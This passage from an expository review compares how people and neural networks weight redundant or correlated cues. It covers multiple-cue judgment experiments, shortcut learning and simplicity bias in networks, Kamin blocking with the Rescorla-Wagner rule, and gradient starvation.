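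The difference in consistency is partly arithmetic. When two cues rise and fall together, their sum varies more, so random errors of the same size account for a smaller share of the variation in people's judgments. If people in both tasks added the cues and made random errors with a variance of 1, the same as each cue, their consistency would be 0.89 with the positive correlation and 0.65 with the negative one. But their achievement would also differ, at 0.37 and 0.61, and Schmitt and Dudycha found no such gap. If the two groups used similar weights, the negative-redundancy group must also have made larger random errors. Schenck had tried a similar calculation and found that consistency rose more in the more predictable tasks than it would have if the weights had stayed the same.

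The students' failure with negative validities suggests that they already expected higher cues to mean higher answers. Rolison, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Dual-processes in learning and judgment*, found that automatic processes help people learn cues that predict positively, and that the need for controlled attention depends on a cue's sign. The students' expectation would also make it hard to discover that a cue with a positive validity should be subtracted. It resembles the starting weights in the previous section, which influence the rule a training procedure finds.

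Ten students per condition is too few to show that redundancy has no effect on achievement, and other studies have found effects. Holzworth summarises a 1973 dissertation by Schmitt in which achievement was significantly lower at a cue correlation of 0.95 than at 0.12, again in a highly predictable task with validities held constant. Lindell and Stewart (1974) tested 80 students at five correlations from −0.8 to 0.8 and found better performance at lower redundancy. Brehmer (1974), with 128 students working together on inference tasks, found that correlated cues helped a little at first but did not change the final level of performance.

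### Knowing the correlation without using it

People can learn that redundant cues are correlated, so failing to notice the correlation is probably not why they give those cues the wrong weights. In 1972, Knowles and colleagues asked 36 students which combinations of cue values were likely to occur, and used the answers to work out the correlation each student had learned. The students had learned the correlation, but how accurately depended on its sign and size.

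Armelius and Armelius (1973) asked 42 students to reproduce the cue correlation and the validities (each cue's correlation with the answer) after a learning task. When the cues had been correlated, at 0.4 or 0.8, the students gave correlations that were close to the real ones but did not differ between the two levels. They also reproduced most of the validities well. Armelius and Armelius attributed poor performance to an inability to adjust the cue weights. In a second experiment, with 64 students, they found that people could use the validities but not the correlation between the cues.

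*Information integration in multiple cue judgment* (Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson, 2008) proposes a mechanism that would produce this gap. Under this hypothesis, people explicitly work out each cue's effect and add the effects together, while their knowledge of how the cues correlate is implicit in their memory of individual examples. A person could then recognise an unusual combination of cues without changing how they weigh the cues.

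People also seem to share weight between correlated cues. In *A Behavioral Assessment of the Weights Applied to Redundant Cues* (Cuqlock, 1983), 39 students learned about five cues and then chose which ones to use for their predictions. As the two most valid cues became more redundant, the weight on the best cue fell steadily, partly because the second-best gained weight. Miller and Sarafino (1970) similarly found that when the three weakest of five cues correlated with one another at 0.75, students gave them too much weight and achieved less than students with uncorrelated cues.

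People make the same mistake with advice. *Majority rules: how good are we at aggregating convergent opinions?* reviews experiments in which people combined opinions that were correlated to different degrees. In some, the experimenters told participants about the correlation, for example that forecasters' errors correlated at about 0.8. In others, participants could infer it from the advisers' past opinions. Participants consistently failed to take the correlation into account.

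People can sometimes learn the best weights for correlated cues, but they don't do so reliably. In Brehmer's 1974 experiment, participants learned the best weights when the task was highly predictable, but there was no sign that they did when it was less predictable. An earlier experiment by Brehmer, with 40 students who moved from one task to another, did not support the idea that people match their weights to the cues' validities.

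### Does redundancy help across many studies?

Karelaia and Hogarth combined 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching was 0.81, and consistency was 0.80. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments.

Average achievement was 0.61 without redundancy, 0.53 with some and 0.54 with high redundancy. But tasks with redundant cues also tended to have more cues, and people matched the best weights less well when there were more than three cues. After controlling for the number of cues and for predictability, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant effect of redundancy on achievement or consistency. Matching was still lower with higher redundancy (*p* = 0.009), although another way of fitting the regression gave a weaker result (*p* = 0.07). Schmitt and Dudycha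 found broadly the same pattern for matching and achievement.

The results for learning seem to point the other way. Karelaia and Hogarth multiplied matching by consistency to measure performance separately from how predictable the task was. When cues were highly redundant, this product averaged 0.83 if people had blocks of trials to learn from and 0.46 if they did not. Without redundancy, it averaged 0.73 with those blocks and 0.72 without them. They conclude that redundancy is crucial for successful learning.

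That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the comparison for high redundancy rests on 12 environments with learning and 13 without, drawn from different studies with different tasks. When Karelaia and Hogarth looked at improvement from the first block to the last, redundancy had a positive effect on achievement in some of their regressions but not all. "High" redundancy also begins at an average cue correlation of only 0.4, far below the near-perfect correlations that make a spurious cue hard to detect.

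Feedback had a clearer effect. *Outcome feedback* is the right answer after each judgment, while *task information* describes the relations in the task, such as how much weight each cue deserves. The product of matching and consistency rose by an average of 0.35 with task information, 0.17 with outcome feedback and 0.28 with no feedback. People who received task information had started from a lower level. Task information still helped after the researchers controlled for this, but they found no evidence that outcome feedback did.

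In an experiment with 30 students by Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973), those who saw the right answer after each trial did worse than those who received information about the task instead, and seeing the answers hindered improvement. But Castellan (1974) gave 972 students the right answers and also gave some of them periodic summaries of the cues' validities or of how they had used the cues. No summary improved performance, and most made it worse.

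The label on a training image is also outcome feedback, and when two cues agree, it cannot correct a learner who used the wrong one. Telling the learner which cue matters could correct the mistake, if the learner can use that information.

### Do people switch to simpler rules?

People can also ignore some redundant cues. Take-the-best models this strategy for deciding which of two options has the higher value. It checks the cues in order of importance, stops at the first cue that favours one option, and chooses that option. Lee and Zhang (2012) explain in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments* that the strategy relies partly on correlated information, because what a person finds early in the search predicts what they would find later.

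Simulations support the idea that ending the search for information early reduces accuracy only slightly when cues are highly redundant, and that combining all the information works better when cues are less redundant. People appear to take advantage of this. In two experiments, participants repeatedly inferred which of two options, described by several cues, had the higher value. Simple rules that focus on part of the information predicted their inferences better when redundancy was high, even when participants had no earlier feedback from which to learn how accurate each strategy was.

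Stopping early is sensible while the cues stay correlated, especially if looking up each cue takes effort. But it leaves the person dependent on whichever cue comes first, which could mislead them if the cues later stop being correlated. The remaining cues can also matter even when the correlation is high. In Schmitt and Dudycha's task with a correlation of 0.89, someone who used only the first cue would lose much of the available accuracy.

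Adults often combine cues badly. *Probabilistic cue combination* describes the dilution effect, in which adults make less accurate predictions from a strong and a weak cue together than from the strong cue alone. In the same research, 11-month-old infants combined the two kinds of cue correctly. This is a reason to be careful about treating the use of simple rules as a failure to learn.

### Can people say which cues they use?

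Unlike the image classifiers described earlier, people can be asked which cues they use, but their answers are only partly informative. According to *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, experts such as physicians can judge accurately from several cues but often have poor insight into how they do it. In training experiments, researchers have compared people's ratings of each cue's relevance with the weights estimated from their judgments. The results suggest that people are conscious of only part of how they make their judgments.

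Brehmer and Qvarnström (1973) got a more favourable result with 60 students making fictitious medical diagnoses. The students could not work out the best weights from experience, but they could report the weights they were using, and their reports corresponded closely to the correlations between the cues and their judgments. With highly redundant cues, the same agreement would be weaker evidence that people know their own weights, because judgments then also correlate with cues that the person ignores.

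Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher (1970) tested how useful people's descriptions of their own rules are to others. They asked 96 students to predict another person's judgments about the growth of developing countries. Students who first saw a regression analysis of that person's judgments learned to predict them with substantial accuracy. Those who saw the person's own description, in words or numbers, did significantly worse.

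Mumpower and Hammond showed in 1974 that people can also watch someone make judgments without learning the rule behind them. They trained 16 students to rely on one of two cues and ignore the other, then paired students who had learned opposite rules. Each pair had to agree on a joint judgment in each of ten trials. The cues correlated at 0.90 for half the pairs and were uncorrelated for the rest. Each student then predicted their partner's judgments. Students who had worked with uncorrelated cues predicted much more accurately (*p* < 0.001), but the difference disappeared once the correlated-cue pairs had also worked through a set of trials with uncorrelated cues.

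This is a close human parallel to evaluating a model on held-out data with the same correlation as its training data.

### Meaningful cues and perfect redundancy

Most of these experiments gave small groups of students meaningless numbers as cues. The average environment in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis had 19 participants, and most laboratory tasks had no redundancy. People may do better when they understand what the cues represent. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1974) gave 200 students tasks in which one cue was useful mostly for correcting the other, like the lorry's empty weight. The students could use that cue when the cues had meaningful labels, but only in the less predictable of two tasks.

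The cues in these experiments also seldom agreed perfectly. At a correlation of 0.89, the cues differ enough for a learner to find the best weights in principle. In the star-and-moon images, the cues always agreed.

Eimas (1969) came closer to that situation with 270 children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. They learned to choose between objects when two, three or four visual cues all indicated the right choice. The cues were available together, unlike in blocking experiments, where a learner masters one cue before meeting another. Eimas then tested the children on each cue separately. Except in one training condition, they had learned something about two cues, often three and occasionally four, and older children had learned about more of them. When more cues were relevant, the children learned less about each one, and those in kindergarten and second grade also learned about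 fewer cues in total.

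## Which cue does a neural network take when several would do?

A linear model that starts from zero weights and learns from two identical cues gives each cue half the weight. But cues in real data usually differ in size. For example, grass can fill most of a photograph of a cow. Gradient descent gives a larger cue more influence even when it predicts no better than a smaller one.

Suppose the right answer is 1 or −1. The intended cue, *c*, equals the answer, and the spurious cue, *s*, equals three times the answer. The model outputs *ac* + *bs*, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so *b* always moves three times as far as *a*. The error reaches zero when *a* + 3*b* = 1, which happens at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The spurious cue then supplies 90% of the output. When the cues conflict, as with *c* = 1 and *s* = −3, the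 output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model follows the spurious cue.

Each cue's share of the output is proportional to the square of its size, so the shares are in the ratio 1 to 9. Repeating a cue across pixels has the same effect. If one cue appears in a single pixel and the other in nine equally bright pixels, the nine pixels together also supply 90% of the output. Rescaling the inputs so that every pixel varies by the same amount removes the advantage of a brighter pixel, but not that of a cue that covers more pixels.

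### When availability outweighs predictivity

A cue's *availability* is how easily a learner can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues created artificial datasets in which they could set a cue's availability separately from how well it predicted the label. Each example had one number for the intended cue and one for the spurious cue. The sign of the intended cue's number gave the right class 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each number by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results to make the input. Scaling a cue up made it more available. They could also make a cue less available by first passing it through layers of a random network, which a model would have to undo.

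They then tested the trained models on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers, so that the cues were no longer correlated, and compared the answers with those of the statistically optimal classifier. When both cues were right 90% of the time, an eight-layer network relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, it relied more on the spurious cue even when that cue was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks also favoured a cue that had passed through fewer random layers.

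In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even when its colour was less predictive. In bird photographs from Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on photographs where the two cues conflicted fell much more than it would have for the optimal classifier. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed parts of the background or took away the background's colour.

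*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for images in which texture matters. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad patterns of light and dark), even though the many high-frequency components that make up fine texture predicted the label better.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer of units between the input and the output. The units use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let *m* be a cue's size and μ the distance of each class's average from zero on that cue before scaling. More predictive cues have a larger μ. The network's output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *m*μ. If two cues are equally predictive, the larger one has more influence, and a cue with half the μ of another has more influence if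 it is more than twice as large. The derivation approximates the ReLU calculation and assumes almost no variation within each class. A simulation with the exact calculation showed the same pattern, though the variation within classes was still small.

### Why the linear models showed little bias

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the worked example. The main difference is the correlation between the cues, which in their experiments was 0.6 within each class, or about 0.85 overall when both cues were right 90% of the time. The cues therefore disagreed often enough for the data to determine the best weights. If a cue becomes three times as large in such a dataset, its best weight falls to a third and its contribution stays the same. With perfect correlation, how much the model relies on each cue depends instead on how fast each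 weight grows.

When the cues are almost perfectly correlated, gradient descent can learn to rely on the intended cue alone, but only slowly. Suppose the cues in the worked example disagree in 1% of cases and the intended cue is always right. The best weights are now *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Gradient descent still moves the weights quickly to about 0.1 and 0.3, then approaches the best weights about 280 times more slowly. If training stops early in this slower phase, the model will still follow the spurious cue.

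The paper's proof that linear networks are unbiased uses a narrower definition of bias. It counts a network as biased if the relative pattern of its outputs is more sensitive to the size of one cue than to the size of another. In the proof's formula for a linear network's output, changing a cue's size scales all the outputs by the same factor, so the network counts as unbiased. The proof also assumes almost no variation within a class, which makes the cues almost perfectly correlated, and the formula still gives the same 1-to-9 split as the worked example.

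### When every cue is equally useful

Size is only one source of availability. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) gave both of their cues exactly 27 pixels. One cue was whether scattered pixels were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corners. The other was the combination of three small plus signs and crosses placed at random. Either cue alone identified the class. A network trained on both scored 96% on new images with only the scattered pixels but 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols.

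The network could learn the symbols, because it scored 100% on them after training on symbols alone, but this took an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scattered pixels. When the researchers made the scattered pixels misleading in 23% of the training images, the network learned both cues and scored 85% on the symbols alone.

Scimeca and colleagues compared more cues, using training images in which colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same answer. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. The convolutional network also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The order varied little across ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour as a usable cue, size took its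 place.

When ethnicity, gender and age were equally useful for classifying faces, the same networks relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and age. None of these cues fully explained their perfect accuracy on matched cases, so the networks had probably also found a cue the researchers had not labelled.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to follow each cue, slightly changed their weights at random, and measured the error on the matched images. The error rose less for networks that followed colour, so these networks lay in a flatter, wider region of low error. The researchers then retrained the altered networks on matched images only. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had followed the other cues gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. Training may therefore find the colour rule more often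 because more settings of the weights lead to it.

Scimeca and colleagues argue that simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. One measure of a function's simplicity is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. This can't be calculated in general, so they looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. It needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which the networks relied on the cues, although the measurements of the low-error regions put shape ahead of size.

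The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The theory behind it puts an upper limit on how often random weights can produce a complex function, but gradient descent does not choose weights at random. The measure of complexity also depends on the kind of network. In the star-and-moon experiment, for example, position was easy for the fully connected network to extract but not for the convolutional one.

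### Simplicity and the amount of data

Researchers call the tendency to learn simple functions *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues showed an extreme case in 2020 using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was replaced. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the most important features inside such networks did respond to the photographs.

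How strongly a network favours the simpler cue can depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is *L* + *ND*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.02 bits per example, it gives the shorter total only when there are more than 100,000 examples. If the cues are perfectly correlated, the intended rule saves nothing per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter total however much data there is.

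Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. They predicted how much data networks would need before relying more on one cue than another, and these predictions correlated at 0.976 with the observed amounts. More data did not always help. When each image also carried a complicated watermark that predicted the label very well in training, networks relied most on the digit at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark as the amount grew. The theory compares rules that each use a single cue, so it predicts sudden switches, but the networks changed gradually.

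### A proof for an easy cue and a hard one

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) made the intended cue difficult by defining it as the *exclusive or* (XOR) of two inputs, which is true when they differ. Neither input alone helps predict the XOR, so a network has to combine them. Each example in the proof is a list of *d* values, each 1 or −1. The XOR of the first two determines the label, the third is a spurious cue that usually matches the label, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each adjustment on a random batch of examples.

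Training has three phases. In the first, which is very short, a unit's weight on the spurious cue and its output weight come to have the same sign if they differ. In the second, the two weights reinforce each other, and the weight on the spurious cue grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow by a similar percentage at each step, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*. By the end of the second phase, the network's answers almost always follow the spurious cue.

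The final phase takes most of training. The network already classifies the matched cases confidently, so they cause little further change. The spurious weight grows more slowly, but it is now large enough to suppress the growth of the XOR weights, an effect related to gradient starvation. As *d* increases, accuracy approaches 100% on matched cases and 0% on conflict cases. By then, the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the spurious cue.

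The proof requires the share of conflict cases to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. In simulations with a large enough fixed share, some units learned XOR later in training while others kept the spurious cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model with one unit, the XOR weight initially grows at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*)log((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the share of conflict cases. This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are conflict cases, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. As in the linear example, rare conflict cases can still correct the network, but slowly.

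### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* is a tool for calculating how fast a network learns different patterns. For any two inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The value might be high for two photographs with grassy backgrounds, for instance. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training.

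Researchers can then divide the network's output into *eigenfunctions*, patterns across the inputs that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, *k*, that determines how fast the network learns it. The remaining error in the pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−η*kt*), where η is the learning rate and *t* is the training time. In the linear example with 1% conflict cases, the eigenvalues are about 9.96 and 0.036, so the network learns the first pattern, which is mostly the spurious cue, about 280 times as fast as the correction.

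*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in linear networks, patterns associated with larger groups of similar examples have larger eigenvalues when the groups' averages are about equally far from zero. Patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster, so the network quickly learns a shortcut that most training examples share. In small convolutional networks, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues tended to depend on spurious cues, such as the background in Waterbirds. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that networks quickly learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In the paper's coloured-digit dataset, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variation.

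A group's size can still matter after training has finished. Lim and colleagues give a formula for the final weight on the direction that identifies each group, when these directions are perpendicular. If every group's average is a distance of 1 from zero, the weight is π/(σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the variance within groups. If one group of matched cases makes up 47.5% of the data and one group of conflict cases makes up 2.5%, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024 at a variance of 1, a 13-fold difference. At a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. When examples vary a lot, extra weight on a rare group's direction adds noise to the predictions for all the other groups.

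These final weights are those of the best linear predictor for the training data, so Hermann and colleagues would not count them as bias. Lim and colleagues show that changing the loss function might not solve the problem. Earlier work attributed the problem to standard training, which was said to push networks to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible, but the shortcut still had more influence under a strong penalty on large outputs.

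### How far does this apply to large pretrained models?

The theory describes networks that start from random weights, often with a single hidden layer or none. A large pretrained model has already learned from other data, which changes how easily it can extract each cue. It probably also tends to rely on easily extracted cues, but a particular order, such as colour before shape, may not carry over.

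The optimiser can also affect which cues a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, leads networks to learn a richer set of features than SGD does and makes them more robust to spurious cues. A proof about SGD may therefore overstate the simplicity bias of large models, which developers often train with Adam or its variants. However, Adam does not remove the problem. Scimeca and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of network with it, and both still relied mainly on colour.

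Several experiments suggest that pretraining changes availability. Hermann and colleagues took an image model pretrained on ImageNet, froze it and trained only a new output layer. Pretraining helped, but the model still relied more on the bird when the background was made less available. Marty and colleagues offer the explanation that pretraining already supplies part of the description of a complex rule, so a model should need fewer new examples to adopt it.

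Lim and colleagues measured availability directly in a pretrained ResNet-18, by how well labels aligned with the kernel's fastest-learned patterns. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they had found the shortcut labels by examining the network's predictions, so the result is better evidence about why the network relied on those shortcuts than about whether that reliance was predictable.

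*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) provides some evidence from language models. It studied further training by reward and used probes to measure how easily each cue could be extracted from GPT-2. A shorter description length means a cue is easier to extract. In the sentiment tasks, the spurious cue's description length ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the intended cue, so designers cannot assume that the shortcut will always be the simpler cue.

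*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) varied how easily small models could identify a text's language while keeping the content the same. The models learned facts in artificial languages that shared no words, so any word revealed the language. When the models instead read the text one lower-case character at a time, the language was harder to identify, and they did better at applying facts learned in one language to questions in another.

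Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They tested eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion weights. For example, they gave each continent an arbitrary animal label and taught a model the labels for some places without explaining the rule. If a model that had learned "crab" for Paris also answered "crab" for Munich, that was evidence that it had used the continent. Before this training, they measured how well a linear probe could recover the continent from the model's internal activity. Across 70 such relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on new examples at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, and predicted that success better than whether the model could state the original fact.

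The models' wrong labels also tended to match the probe's guesses. This supports the idea that earlier training determines which information a model can easily build on. But the experiment did not give the models two competing cues, so it does not show how well the probe would predict which cue they would rely on.

A developer could use such probes to compare suspected cues in a pretrained model before training it further. The method is harder to apply when a model learns from examples in its prompt, which does not change its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that earlier work had linked extractability to how pretrained models generalise, but that extending the idea to prompts is not straightforward.

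## Does the cue learned first keep out the others?

The theories above mostly describe learners that encounter every cue from the start. A learner may also master one cue before it encounters another, for example when a developer trains a model on one dataset and then on a second. Psychologists have studied this in animals since the 1960s and found that an animal often learns little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the outcome. They call this effect *blocking*.

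Leon Kamin first showed the blocking effect in rats that had learned to press a bar for food. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes the experiment. One group heard a noise 16 times, each time followed by a brief foot shock. This group then had eight more trials in which the noise and a light came on together, again followed by a shock. A control group received only the eight trials with both cues. Finally, Kamin presented the light alone.

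Frightened rats stop pressing the bar, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the light by the total number during the light and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means no fear, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing completely. The ratio was about 0.05 in the control group but 0.45 in the group that already knew the noise. Both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often, but only the control group learned to fear it.

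*Overshadowing* is a similar effect that needs no earlier training. Kamin found that rats could learn to fear a quiet noise on its own, but when he trained the noise together with the light, the noise later produced almost no fear. The light was the more salient cue, which is roughly what availability means for a network. Blocking can reverse the advantage of the more salient cue. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell appears, the squirrel may ignore it, even though the smell is more noticeable than the shape.

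Psychologists test people with less unpleasant outcomes. *Evidence of absence* describes a task in which participants play a hospital inspector and rate how likely foods are to cause food poisoning. They learn that food A causes it, and then that A and B together do. They also learn that C and D together cause it, without having seen either alone. Blocking means that they rate B as less dangerous than D.

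*Classical Conditioning* reports signs that animals notice the second, blocked cue but learn that it is redundant. These animals resemble the people in the previous experiments who learned how two cues were correlated but did not use that knowledge.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule. Each cue has an associative strength, *V*, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

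Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here λ is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it does not. Σ*V* is the total strength of the cues present, or how strongly the animal expects the shock. The difference, λ − Σ*V*, is the *prediction error*. Of the two parts of the learning rate, α depends on how salient the cue is and β depends on the outcome.

If αβ is 0.25 for both cues, Kamin's experiment works out as follows:

| Trial | Cues present | Expectation | Error | Noise strength afterwards | Light strength afterwards |
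|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noise | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | noise | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.438 | 0 |
| 3 | noise | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.578 | 0 |
| 16 | noise | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 17 | noise and light | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.992 | 0.003 |
| 18 | noise and light | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| 24 | noise and light | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

By the time the light appears, the noise already predicts the shock almost perfectly, so there is hardly any error left to learn from. If the noise predicted it fully, the error would be zero and the light would gain nothing. In the control group, both cues start at zero. The light's strength rises to 0.250, 0.375 and 0.438 in the first three trials and reaches 0.498 after eight, about 100 times its strength in the other group. On its own, the light would have reached 0.900 in eight trials, so the rule also produces overshadowing. (It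 does not specify how strength turns into behaviour, so a strength of 0.498 could be enough to stop a rat from pressing.)

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent for a linear predictor. Let *x* be 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The prediction is then Σ*Vx*, and half the squared error is ½(λ − Σ*Vx*)². Its slope with respect to one cue's strength is −(λ − Σ*Vx*)*x*. Gradient descent therefore changes that strength by a learning rate times (λ − Σ*Vx*)*x*, which is the Rescorla-Wagner change for a cue that is present.

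We can give a cue salience α by setting *x* to √α instead of 1 when the cue is present. Its weight then changes in proportion to √α, so its contribution to the prediction changes in proportion to α. Salience is therefore the square of a cue's size, which is why the spurious cue in the earlier linear example, three times as large as the intended one, ended up with 90% of the output.

A linear learner shows blocking when it starts with all its weight on the spurious cue. If it then sees only matched cases, its error is always zero, so the intended cue gains no weight. But if the light (the intended cue) occurs without the noise (the spurious cue) and a shock still follows, the error is nearly 1, and the light gains about 0.25 in one trial. Under this rule, blocking lasts only as long as the first cue keeps predicting the outcome.

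The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when a shock follows them on every trial. Suppose an animal learns about two cues separately until each has a strength of 1, and then meets them together. It expects a total of 2 but receives an outcome worth 1, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength. Rescorla reported this effect, called overexpectation, in 1970. Soto (2018) points out in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that models of this kind had predicted it before then. Overexpectation is good evidence that cues share one prediction error, because counting how often each cue comes before a shock would not produce it.

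### Is blocking reliable?

Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, reported 15 experiments with mice and rats, using both shocks and food. None found a significant blocking effect. The combined results gave a Bayes factor of 0.13, meaning they were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. The last experiment used 60 rats to closely repeat a published study that had found blocking, and it had an estimated chance of over 90% of detecting an effect of the published size.

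Maes and colleagues first trained their control animals on another cue, so that both groups had the same amount of experience before the two cues appeared together. Kamin's control group had no such training, and Maes and colleagues argue that designs like Kamin's can produce a difference that is not really blocking. They also suggest that journals may have published experiments that found blocking more readily than those that did not.

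Soto replied that theory predicted most of the failures. In ten of the experiments, the two cues presented together were both sounds. In several newer models, animals treat a combination of similar cues partly as something new, so what they learned about the first cue does not fully carry over. If only 60% of the first cue's strength carries over in the Rescorla-Wagner example, the error starts at 0.4, and the second cue can gain a strength of about 0.2. In three other experiments, the control animals barely responded to the second cue, so blocking could not have made the response much weaker.

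That leaves two experiments, both with mice. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* does find blocking in mice, but a visual cue can block another cue only if its training continues well after the animals' response to it has levelled off. Soto suggests that those two experiments may not have met this condition.

In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018), Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that other researchers had found blocking with cues of the same kind. The models Soto cites predict weaker blocking in such cases, and none only under extreme assumptions. In the two-sound experiments where the team had recorded responses during training, they also found little sign that learning had failed to carry over from the first cue to the pair. They estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking.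 If so, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about six in a million. But that calculation uses published effect sizes, which are probably too large if failures went unpublished.

Seraganian also criticizes Maes and colleagues for averaging up to ten tests of the light, whereas Kamin used only the first. No shock follows the light during testing, so the fear fades in both groups and the difference between them can shrink.

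Maes and colleagues accept that blocking is a real effect, so the dispute is about when it occurs. Soto's explanation is plausible for many of the failures, but Soto knew of no direct test of whether similar cues weaken blocking. Blocking can fail in people too. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found none when healthy adults learned a location in a virtual water maze, and it notes that all the cues were visual. *Ears Wide Shut* suggests blocking as one possible reason why none of more than 1,100 people had realised that the sound of an arriving elevator indicates its direction, but it did not test this.

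The Rescorla-Wagner prediction that a second cue gains nothing is therefore too strict for animals, though it follows mathematically for a linear model trained on squared error. Deep networks fall between the two, because they follow gradient descent but can also change how they represent the cues.

### Gradient starvation

Classification networks usually learn with *cross-entropy loss*, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. With two classes, an example's influence on the next adjustment to the network is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. If the network then learns to identify the animal in a photograph from the background, and gives the right answer a probability of 99%, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the photograph has only a fiftieth of its initial influence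 on what the network learns about the animal itself.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They described frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. The cues can be present together from the beginning, as in overshadowing, but the network learns one sooner, and that cue then acts like the noise in Kamin's experiment. Conditioning is only an analogy, though. One difference is that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the second cue can keep gaining influence very slowly.

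In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens in a simplified two-class problem with a very wide network and two features of unequal strength that are linked across the training examples.

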